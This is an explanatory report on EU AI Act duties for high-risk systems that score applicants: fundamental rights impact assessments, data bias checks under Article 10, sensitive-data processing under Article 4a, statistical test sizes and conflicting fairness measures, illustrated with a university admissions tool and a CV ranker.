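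The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the elements has changed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) goes further and recommends that organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and redo the assessment after a material change in the model, the provider or the context. Article 27 leaves it to the deployer to notice such changes, so a university that doesn't look for them is unlikely to update its assessment.

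After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27(3) allows an exemption from this duty in the exceptional cases that Article 46(1) covers. The deployer doesn't need approval or have to wait for a reply. Deployers that are public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database. Article 27 doesn't give applicants a right to read the full document.

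### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

Most organisations that evaluate people with AI already have to carry out a similar assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Its examples include systematic automated evaluation of people, including profiling, as a basis for decisions that significantly affect them. Ranking CVs with AI almost certainly qualifies. The GDPR therefore still applies to the private employer, even though Article 27 does not, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the employer to use the provider's instructions for the GDPR assessment.

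| | Provider's risk management | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | AI Act, Article 9 | AI Act, Article 27 | GDPR, Article 35 |
| **Who** | Every provider of a high-risk system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, certain lenders and insurers | Any organisation, public or private, that decides on high-risk processing of personal data |
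| **When** | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates | Before processing, with reviews |
| **Express test of necessity and proportionality** | No | No | Yes |
| **If much risk remains** | The provider may not treat the system as compliant | No stated consequence | The organisation must consult the data protection authority |
| **Who sees it** | Authorities on request | The market surveillance authority, except in some cases under Article 46(1) | The data protection authority, mainly on request |

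Before July 2026, the AI Act provided that the fundamental rights assessment should "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The Digital Omnibus replaced this rule. According to the official EU text, if a data protection assessment already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to or copy the relevant sections. It must still produce a fundamental rights assessment and fill in whatever is missing.

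*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) compares the information in the two assessments so that software can reuse DPIA information in the FRIA. For each possible consequence of using a system, the proposed tool guides the user through the person affected, the right at stake, the kind of impact and a suitable remedy, in that order. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both assessments in a 64-page form. It covers necessity, proportionality and the opinion of the people concerned in the data protection part.

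Copying from an earlier impact assessment is safest for facts, such as the description of the process and the groups of applicants, and riskier for the analysis. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* notes that earlier impact assessments mostly dealt with one right or a group of related rights, whereas Article 27 seems to require a review of all the rights a system may affect. A university might find that it processes every applicant's data lawfully, securely and accurately, and still overlook that the tool gives low scores to people who missed a year of school through illness.

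### The official template

The AI Office must supply a questionnaire for the assessment and has drafted one with input from FRA. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must carry out the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on their own systems.

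Deployers will have to use the template, although Article 27(5) presents it as an aid, because they must submit the completed template to the authority. The AI Office also plans to offer it as an online tool. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, less than eleven months after the consultation closes. In that time, the AI Office must finish the template and universities must learn to use it.

The network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), asked for public consultation on the template and for accompanying guidance, and the Commission has now provided at least a draft of both. ENNHRI also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 requires neither, so a university may have its procurement office complete the form.

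### Whether risks to rights can be measured

Both assessments rely on a concept of risk that comes from product safety, and critics doubt that it works for rights. Their case has four steps:

1. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.
2. To judge whether one risk is greater than another, or whether the overall risk is acceptable, an assessor must compare the severity of different harms.
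3. Harms to different rights have no common unit. Nobody can say how many leaked essays are as bad as one discriminatory rejection.
4. The result therefore depends on a value judgement that the definition does not supply.

The assessment depends mostly on the third step. Meding cites legal scholars who argue that fundamental rights are not absolute, have no hierarchy, cannot be quantified, and apply case by case. If so, no formula can express one right in terms of another.

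The Act defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. It does not require organisations to multiply the two, but many use risk tables that do. Suppose a university rates each from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings. A very likely but trivial delay in sending out decisions would score 4 (4 × 1), the same as an unlikely but very serious exclusion of blind applicants (1 × 4).

But the numbers only show an order, so 4 doesn't mean "four times as bad as 1". The university could just as well have labelled the severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8. The exclusion would then score 8 and the delay still 4, though nothing about the tool would have changed.

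Averaging severity scores across rights can also hide a serious effect on one of them. If a tool has a severity of 1 for three rights and 4 for the fourth, the average is 1.75, which seems low.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) objects that Article 27 addresses rights only indirectly, because element (d) concerns risks of harm, and argues that rights can be assessed directly. The difference can matter when a right is interfered with but no harm is evident. If the admissions tool infers an applicant's religion from her essay and she still gets a place, she may have suffered no identifiable harm, but the university has interfered with her private life.

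### The replies

Lawyers can reply that courts regularly weigh rights without measuring them in a common unit. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limitation of a right must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A judge checks these conditions in order and doesn't add up scores. For example, if a university could produce nearly the same admissions list from grades and references alone, analysing essays would be unnecessary, and a low risk score couldn't justify it.

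This is a good answer to the claim that rights cannot be weighed at all, but it helps less with prediction. A court hears both sides and decides one case after the event, whereas the university has to judge 20,000 cases in advance and is itself an interested party. Article 27 also doesn't expressly require a proportionality test, so a deployer that wants one has to take it from its data protection assessment or add one itself.

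Others try to make severity more precise. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to hybrid methods that consider how severe an interference is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, severity similarly depends on the scale of an impact, the number of people affected and how far a remedy is possible. The assessor still has to make a value judgement, but such criteria show where it was made, so others can dispute a specific step.

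Deployers could also ask the people affected. Someone whose schooling was interrupted by cancer treatment can probably judge better than an admissions officer what losing another year would mean. But Article 27 does not require consultation, and Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* argues that affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work. Giving them that information is harder in admissions than at a workplace with a works council, because next year's applicants don't yet know that they will apply.

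The critics are right about single scores, but the replies show that assessors can still compare risks to the same right in a disciplined way. They can reasonably say, for example, that losing a place is worse than waiting two weeks for one. This does not solve the problem of Article 9(5), which requires a judgement on the *overall* residual risk. The safest approach is to treat a system as acceptable only if its risk to each right is acceptable on its own, and then to check whether several smaller risks fall on the same people.

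### Published methods

Several methods already exist, including one for EU-funded researchers in Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. The Commission's research department published it, but it isn't official EU guidance. The method starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks, followed by analysing and managing them. The publication includes separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, and a step-by-step case. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. It therefore avoids both arithmetical problems described above.

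*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published with ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is mainly for public authorities, who may find it more useful. It divides the assessment into five phases, bases them on human rights standards and includes a questionnaire. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the aim as meaningful governance rather than formal compliance. Private employers can use the guide voluntarily.

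The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released free software for assessing risks to fundamental rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that it runs on ordinary desktop computers and rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Software like this makes it less likely that a deployer overlooks a right, but the quality of the result depends on the information the user enters, such as how many of a university's applicants had to interrupt their schooling.

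### An assessment of the admissions tool

The following example uses invented figures and rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The university tries the tool on last year's 20,000 applications, all of which staff had read in full before admitting 3,000 people. With the tool, staff would read applications in order of score and expect to fill the places after reading about 6,000.

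Last year's applicants included 400 people with gaps in their school records because of illness or disability. Staff admitted 60 of them, or 15%, the same share as for applicants overall. The tool ranks only 24 of these 60 in the top 6,000. The other 36 would have lost their places because nobody would have opened their files.

As a remedy, the university lets applicants declare such a gap, and staff read the file of everyone who does, whatever its score. It expects three in four applicants with a gap to declare it. If the rest fare as such applicants did in the trial, about 9 people a year will still lose a place.

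| Right | Who is at risk, and how | Before measures | Measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination; rights of persons with disabilities | 400 applicants with gaps in their records; 36 lose a place | Likelihood high, severity high | Staff read every file with a declared gap | Likelihood medium, severity high; about 9 people a year |
| Education | Strong applicants with unusual files that the tool underrates | Likelihood medium, severity high | Staff read 500 random files from the bottom 14,000 | Unchanged for most; the sample reveals errors but rescues few people |
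| Private life and data protection | Applicants whose essays mention illness, religion or family problems | Likelihood very high, severity medium | Delete the tool's copies after the admissions round; forbid the provider to train on them | Likelihood very high, severity low |
| Effective remedy | Rejected applicants who don't know what role the score played | Likelihood high, severity medium | Tell all applicants about the tool; staff reread the file after a complaint | Likelihood medium, severity medium |

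For element (e), the university describes how its staff can admit people out of score order. For element (f), it sets up the complaints procedure and names a person who can suspend the tool if the random sample turns up more errors than expected. The university also records that some applicants are 17 and may be less likely to complain or declare an illness on a form.

### Where two competent assessors could disagree

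The assessors may use different denominators. Nine people are 0.045% of all applicants, which makes the likelihood look negligible. They are also 15% of the 60 applicants with gaps whom staff had considered good enough, and 60% of the 15 in that group who don't declare their gap. All three percentages are correct, and Article 27 does not specify which to use. For discrimination, the share of the affected group is more informative, because a small minority can be badly harmed with little effect on the overall percentage.

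Assessors can also disagree about severity. One might rate the harm to a rejected applicant as medium because it is reversible: the applicant can try again next year. Another might rate it as high because some applicants won't try again, and those who do will still have lost a year. Both can cite reversibility as a recognised criterion.

Assessors may also compare the tool with different alternatives. In the example, staff read every file last year, and compared with that, the tool is worse for applicants with gaps. But if the university can no longer afford full readings and would otherwise sort by grades alone, perhaps 45 of the 60 would lose their places, and the tool would look better. Whether an assessor approves the tool therefore depends on the alternative they choose. Since a deployer can always describe a worse alternative, the assessment should at least explain why the chosen one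 is realistic.

Finally, the university still admits 3,000 people, so other applicants receive the nine places. An assessor who adds up gains and losses finds no net harm to the right to education, but one who looks at each person's claim to equal treatment doesn't accept that one applicant's gain makes up for another's loss. The second view fits discrimination law better, since someone else's admission does not defeat an unlawfully rejected applicant's claim.

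The authority may never have to choose between these assessments. Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable. If the university describes the nine lost places accurately, sends in the form and meets its other duties, it has complied with Article 27 and may start using the tool. Each of the nine applicants could still sue for discrimination.

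## Checking the data for bias

The university's trial showed that the admissions tool ranked 36 strong applicants with gaps in their school records too low. The trial didn't show why, but the most likely explanation is the data. If few people with such gaps got in during earlier years, a tool that learns from those years' admissions will score them low. Article 10 requires the provider to look for problems like this before it sells the system, and to address them.

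Article 10 covers the training data a model learns from, the validation data that help the developer choose between versions, and the testing data used to measure how well the finished system works. The Act doesn't define bias, so Meding borrows a 2021 Commission definition of it as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. Article 10(2)(f) requires a search only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. A CV ranker that prefers short CVs is biased in a statistical sense, but that bias falls under this rule only if, for example, older applicants write longer CVs.

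### What Article 10 requires

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the work in roughly this order:

1. Record the design choices, where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them.
2. Control how staff label, clean and update the data.
3. Write down what the data are supposed to measure.
4. Assess whether enough suitable data exist.
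5. Examine the data for biases of the kinds just mentioned.
6. Take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.
7. Identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The original purpose in step 1 matters because people send in CVs to get a job. Training software on them eight years later is a different purpose, so the provider must justify it under the GDPR.

The data must also be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and the provider must remove errors and fill gaps as far as it can. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) omits that qualification and says the data must be error-free, which no provider with 200,000 old CVs could achieve. The data must reflect the people the system will evaluate and the setting where it will be used. For a CV ranker, those people are applicants, so a dataset of current employees is unsuitable, and CVs from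 the Netherlands may be a poor basis for a tool sold in Portugal.

Deployers have a smaller duty under Article 26. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A university that uploads references for some applicants and forgets them for others would breach this duty.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. Suppose the CV ranker's provider has 200,000 old CVs from its customers, each marked "invited" or "not invited". The provider assumes that the invited applicants were the suitable ones. If recruiters used to turn down applicants with foreign names, the ranker will learn to do the same.

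The database marks the employer's 560 unread CVs "not invited", just like the CVs that the recruiter read and turned down. If the provider retrains the ranker on these records, the ranker's own low rankings become evidence that the applicants were unsuitable. Article 10(2)(f) mentions such feedback loops, in which "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The simplest remedy is to leave unread CVs out of the training data.

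In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the documentation rules into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. Several concern how the provider chose the labels, who annotated the test data and what those annotators knew about the job. Another is about which features the provider assumes will predict good work. Developers can check this with an ablation test, removing one item from every CV and measuring how much the scores change.

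### Outcomes that nobody observed

The admissions tool's provider could train it on first-year results instead of past decisions. But only the 3,000 admitted applicants have such results, and they are not a random sample of the 20,000 who applied.

Suppose staff used to interview borderline applicants, and admitted those with weak school grades only if they interviewed very well. These students then did well at university. The interviews aren't in the data, so the tool finds that weak grades often precede good results and gives grades too little weight. The tool can also underrate applicants. If only a dozen people from evening schools ever got in and three of them dropped out for personal reasons, the tool may mark down hundreds of later applicants from those schools.

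More data of the same kind won't help. The university could admit a few low-scoring applicants at random to see how they do, but that would be hard to justify to the people whose places they took. An easier option is for experienced staff to reread a random sample of rejected files without seeing the score or the earlier decision. This yields opinions rather than actual results, but it covers rejected applicants.

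### Proxies

Deleting the column for sex or ethnic origin does little to reduce bias if other entries, called proxies, reveal the same information. A postcode can indicate ethnic origin, and a career gap can indicate motherhood or illness.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong the proxies in a dataset are by training a second model to guess the protected characteristic from everything else in the dataset. The model's score, the AUC, is the probability that it rates a random person with the characteristic above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Adult, a well-known income dataset, the model guessed people's sex with an AUC of 0.93.

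A high AUC doesn't prove discrimination. For example, a nursing diploma is a good indicator of sex, but a hospital still needs nurses who have one. The provider has to assess how relevant each strong proxy is to a person's ability to do the job. A postcode has almost no relevance, so the provider can remove it. Career gaps are harder to remove because a ranker can infer them from the employment dates.

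Bias can also enter before any scoring, when software turns a CV or a chat into a list of skills. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, warn that a model which rewards confident self-presentation may find fewer skills in people who write cautiously or in a second language. They propose two checks. The first compares how often each skill is assigned to men and to women in historical data. The second swaps gendered expressions in a transcript and tests whether the extracted skills change, which has the advantage of needing no sensitive data about real people.

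### Which bias does the most damage

Providers often try to make a model fairer by collecting more examples from small groups. Ceccon and colleagues tested whether this is the right priority. They deliberately damaged the training data from seven datasets in different ways, trained models on it and tested them on undamaged data. The table shows some of the gaps they found between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, in percentage points. The gap is the difference in how often the model recognises people in each group who belong in the positive category, such as high earners.

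| Dataset and groups | No damage | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of the group's positive labels made negative | All made negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnic groups | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

On the income data, making a fifth of the women's positive labels wrong did as much harm as removing every woman from the training set. Neither change had much effect on the Folktables results, probably because the dataset's features are weak proxies for group membership, and a model can't easily learn to treat a group worse if it can't infer who belongs to it.

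The paper also suggests that, where labels are somewhat biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

The experiments are also a limited guide to admissions and hiring, because none of the datasets contains admissions or recruiters' decisions, and even the "undamaged" data come from an unequal society. Still, a provider with a limited budget should probably check its labels before it buys more CVs. Representation matters most in the testing data, because nobody can measure how a tool treats a group that hardly appears in it.

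Ceccon and colleagues also propose detecting biased labels by checking whether a model is worse at telling positive from negative cases in one group than in the other. This should work if recruiters judged women erratically. But it could miss the bias if they rejected every woman with a career gap, because the model would easily learn such a clear rule.

### Why the check needs sensitive data

Most of these tests require the provider to know who belongs to which group. This is fairly easy for sex and age, which are ordinary personal data. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health (which covers most information about disabilities), unless an exception applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the resulting conflict between the two bodies of law.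 An employer that never asks about ethnic origin protects its applicants' privacy but can't find out whether its ranker puts one ethnic group at the bottom.

Explicit consent is one exception, but an applicant may fear that refusing will count against her, so it is doubtful how freely she consents. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced the narrower Article 10(5) in July 2026, adds another exception. Providers can already use it, although Article 10 doesn't apply to them until December 2027. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this lets them test and correct their systems before then.

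### The conditions of Article 4a

Under Article 4a(1), the provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10. The European Union text sets six further conditions, and all of them must be met:

- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively. A provider that can find the problem with invented CVs must use invented CVs.
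- **(b)** Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The data on applicants' disabilities must not end up in the next training set.
- **(c)** Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
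- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** The provider's GDPR records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

Condition (d) causes the most practical trouble. The university's disability office knows which applicants asked for extra time in exams, and the provider of the admissions tool wants this information too. If the university processes the information under Article 4a, it can't pass the information on. It can run the test itself and send the provider only the totals, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can recognise an individual. It is less clear whether a cloud company that stores the data counts as another party.

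Condition (e) makes it hard to repeat a test. An inspector who arrives two years later can read the report but can't rerun the analysis, and the provider needs new data to check whether the bias has come back.

Article 4a(2) gives a similar permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. So the employer may now check its ranker for ethnic bias, but the paragraph expressly creates no obligation to do so.

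An employer has some reason not to test for bias, because rejected applicants may be able to use a result that reveals bias in court. EU discrimination law doesn't require intent, so ignorance isn't a defence, but a claim is harder to prove without a test result. The provider, however, must examine its data for bias under Article 10. It is an open question whether that duty can ever require it to collect sensitive data. But a provider that could have used Article 4a and chose not to will find it difficult to argue that it examined its tool for disability bias.

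### The dispute over "strictly necessary"

The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus had a looser standard. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion. They supported the wider permission in principle but, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026), wanted to confine it to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The law firm Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal* reports that they also asked the legislators to restore "strictly necessary" in place of "necessary and proportionate".

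They got most of what they asked for. In March, the Council and the Parliament's committees both backed restoring strict necessity for high-risk systems but keeping "necessary and proportionate" for others, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final Regulation requires strict necessity for both. The article leaves out the phrase "sufficiently serious".

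The effect of the word "strictly" is debatable, since condition (a) already rules out sensitive data where other data would do. It probably matters most for how much data a provider may use. If a test needs data on 300 people with a disability, a provider can hardly justify collecting the health records of 20,000 applicants.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, thinks even the final version goes too far. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that this version will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that pseudonymisation is weak protection because AI tools can re-identify people. The risk of re-identification is serious for CVs, because an employment history often identifies someone without a name. EDRi also objects that regulators can't easily supervise systems outside the high-risk category, but this matters less for tools that score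 applicants, since nearly all of them are high-risk.

### Substitutes for sensitive data

Condition (a) makes it important to know how well the alternatives work. The table compares four of them.

| Substitute | Does someone still process sensitive data? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Often not in the test itself | Misses links that the source data don't contain |
| Inferred group membership | Yes, because an inferred ethnic origin is sensitive too | Blurs the groups and usually hides part of the gap |
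| Voluntary survey | Yes, with consent | The people who answer differ from those who don't |
| Trusted third party | Yes, but the provider doesn't see the data | The provider can't check or correct them |

Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. Using a bank's loan decisions as its example, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate sources, some with demographic information and some without, into one artificial test set and finds fairness results close to those from real data. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for audits, is more cautious, citing evidence that reliability varies between the programs that generate such data. For the admissions tool, there may be no source that links disability to the wording of essays, so the generator would have to assume the link that the test is supposed to find. Condition (a) also creates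 a circular problem, because the surest way to show that synthetic data are good enough is to compare them with the real data.

When a minority is small, errors in inferring ethnic origin from names and addresses can make a gap in shortlisting rates look much smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a tool shortlists 10% of them and 20% of everyone else. The inference method correctly identifies 80% of the minority and wrongly assigns 5% of the others to it. The inferred minority then consists of 800 real members and 950 other people. If the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the inferred minority's shortlisting rate is 15.4%, against 19.9% for the rest, so a gap of 10 percentage points appears to be only 4.5.

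The method can also overstate the gap for the minority as a whole. This happens if the ranker penalises only people with obviously foreign names, because those are the people the method identifies. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a paper on insurance, similarly urges more caution with inferred race than regulators and the industry usually show.

Surveys and third parties both depend on trust. A third party can collect the demographic data, link them to the tool's scores and report only the results. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that this requires high response rates, and that some people don't respond because they distrust the third party, fear leaks or don't want to make the effort. The third party can also add random noise to the totals it reports, which protects individuals but makes results for small groups useless.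 An error of five people shifts a rate by 0.25 percentage points in a group of 2,000, and by 25 in a group of 20.

### How many applicants a test needs

Even perfect data may not be enough. Take the miss rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants whom the tool ranks too low for anyone to read their files. (Other measures of fairness have similar problems.) Suppose it is really 30% in a minority and 20% in the majority. The provider wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With equally large samples, the number of qualified people it needs in each group is:

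n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293.2

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.842 corresponds to the 80% power, and 0.25 is the average of the two miss rates. The result, rounded up, is 294 qualified applicants per group. If a fifth of minority applicants are qualified, the provider needs 1,470 minority applicants. If the minority also makes up 5% of all applicants, the provider needs about 29,000 applicants in total. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people, and with miss rates of 25% and 20%, each group needs 1,094 qualified applicants.

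The provider can run the test with fewer applicants if it uses everyone it has from the majority, since the two samples don't have to be the same size. With 19 qualified people from the majority for each one from the minority, 146 qualified people from the minority are enough, which takes about 14,600 applicants in total. The university's 20,000 applications would then be enough for this test, provided somebody has established who was qualified, including among the rejected applicants.

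The employer has too little data from one vacancy to check the ranker for bias. Of its 600 applicants, 30 belong to the minority, and perhaps six of those are qualified. Even if the ranker misses 30% of qualified minority applicants on average, there is a 12% chance that it misses none of these six, in which case the employer would see no errors among them. The employer would need data from around 25 similar vacancies for a meaningful test, and the provider may have changed the ranker by then.

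For a small deployer, testing for ethnic bias under Article 4a(2) is therefore mostly pointless and arguably unlawful, since data that can't be used to tell whether the system is biased are hardly strictly necessary. The provider is better placed to test because it can combine the totals from many customers. But pooling can hide a problem that occurs at only one customer, for instance because its applicants write in a different language.

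Checking combinations of characteristics requires even more applicants. A tool can miss 20% of men, 20% of women and 20% of each ethnic group, yet miss 30% of minority women and 10% of minority men. If women are half of the minority, a test with equal samples needs about 59,000 applicants. For minority women who also have a disability, it needs 588,000, assuming that one in ten has one. Meding notes that it remains open whether the Court of Justice recognises such intersectional discrimination as a separate form of discrimination. Testing every combination also produces false alarms, because when no real difference exists, about one in 20 tests at the 5% significance level will still find one.

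A result of "no significant difference" means little without the sample size. Where the sample is too small, an honest provider records this as a gap in the data under Article 10 and says what it did instead. Paired tests are often the best option. For example, the provider takes 500 CVs, adds a two-year career gap to a copy of each and compares the scores. Because each CV is compared with its own copy, a few hundred can reveal even a small effect. However, such a test finds only the biases that someone thought to look for.

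### When the system rests on a language model

Many newer CV rankers have no training data of their own. They send the CV and the job description to another company's language model and prompt it for a score. The ranker's provider must comply with Article 10 but has never seen the text the model was trained on.

A company that builds a system for ranking people on a general-purpose AI model can't demand much information about that model. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer must give its business customers only general information about the model and the origin of its data. The detailed documentation goes to the AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers largely keeps this division. As amended, Article 25(4) does require the model's supplier and the ranking system's provider to specify the necessary information and technical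 access in a written agreement, even if the model is free. But a software company with ten employees has little influence over a large AI developer's terms.

Article 10 can be read in two ways when a provider only writes instructions for a finished language model. Paragraph 1 covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and a language model is the product of training. On that reading, the provider would have to vouch for billions of pages it can't inspect. On the other reading, the provider trains nothing itself, so it falls under paragraph 6, which limits the requirements to testing data if the system's development doesn't use such techniques. Punzi and colleagues follow the second reading for a recruitment tool without additional training, and direct their questions at the testing data.

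The second reading is more workable and probably right, though it is odd that a provider training a small model on 50,000 carefully checked CVs must document all of them, while one renting a model trained on much of the internet has to document only its test set. If the second provider fine-tunes the rented model on past hiring decisions, those decisions become training data and raise all the same problems with labels.

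The provider can still run paired tests, remove names and postcodes before the CV reaches the model, and have people grade a test set without seeing the model's scores. If it finds bias, it can change the instructions or switch to another model, though it may never learn where the bias came from. The test results hold only for the version tested. The supplier may update the model without changing its name, so the provider should either fix the version in the contract or repeat the tests after every update.

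## Choosing and testing a measure of fairness

A provider with good test data can count how often its tool makes errors for each group of applicants, but it still has to decide which errors matter. A CV ranker could shortlist men and women at the same rate, shortlist the same proportion of good applicants from each group, or ensure that the same proportion of shortlisted men and women are good applicants. It usually can't do all three at once, and the AI Act doesn't specify which should take priority.

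### What the Act requires of a system's results

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, sets no figure and names no metric. The Commission only has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The article mentions bias once, in a rule on systems that learn from their own output.

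Meding notes that Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. Article 9(8) also requires the provider to set its metrics before testing. The provider therefore needs some measure of discrimination but can choose which one.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that this vagueness creates a liability risk and will deter investment. They want vendors to publish several fairness metrics on a public platform. That would make it harder to show only the flattering one, a practice that Meding calls "fairness hacking". It would also be less work than they fear, because seven protected characteristics form only 127 combinations. Their figure of 5,040 scores is the number of orders in which seven characteristics can be listed.

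Meding concludes that the Act mainly regulates what goes into a system. Article 10 covers the datasets, while Article 15 covers biased output only in systems that continue to learn after they are sold, and Meding sees no clear reason for the difference. Technical standards may not fill the gap, because they must stay within the Act, and they may create a false sense of safety. Meding relies on ordinary equality law for the output of other systems.

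This describes Articles 10 and 15 fairly but slightly understates what Article 9 requires. Discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right, and the provider must test the whole system, not only its data. A provider that finds a large gap between men's and women's results therefore can't dismiss it as outside the Act. But the Act doesn't specify how large a gap is too large, so the provider must still consult equality law.

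### What EU equality law prohibits

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a comparable person because of a protected characteristic. A CV ranker that deducts points for a woman's first name does this, even if nobody intended it. Deducting points for maternity leave is very probably direct discrimination too, because Directive 2006/54/EC counts less favourable treatment related to maternity leave as sex discrimination. Employers have almost no defence, apart from narrow exceptions for genuine occupational requirements, such as casting a woman in a female role, and a wider one that lets national law justify some differences by age.

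A rule that looks neutral, such as "rank recent experience higher", can discriminate indirectly. If it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, it is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An airline can probably justify requiring recent flying hours, but an employer hiring a receptionist will find it harder to justify ranking an applicant 200 places lower for spending three years at home with children.

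EU directives protect more characteristics at work than at school:

| Characteristic | Employment and vocational training | General education |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43/EC | Directive 2000/43/EC |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54/EC | No directive |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78/EC | No directive |

The gaps in the last column matter less for universities than they seem to. In *Blaizot* (1988), a case about fees for foreign students of veterinary medicine, the Court of Justice treated most university courses as vocational training because they prepare people for an occupation, but excluded courses that people take only to improve their general knowledge. The same definition probably applies under the equality directives. If it does, a woman applying to study medicine can rely on EU law against sex discrimination if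 the admissions tool underrates her.

If software assigns a girl to a weaker secondary school, she probably can't challenge the decision under the EU's equality directives unless the reason is her ethnic origin. Otherwise she would need to rely on national law, which often goes further, or on Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers more grounds, including language and social origin.

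### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a tool shortlists applicants from two groups of 1,000. Group A contains 400 qualified people and group B contains 200. The tool shortlists 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group, so it shortlists 320 + 60 = 380 people from A and 160 + 80 = 240 from B.

In the formulas below, TP is the number of qualified people on the shortlist, and FP is the number of unqualified people on it. FN is the number of qualified people the tool left out, and TN is the number of unqualified people it left out. N is the size of the group.

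| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
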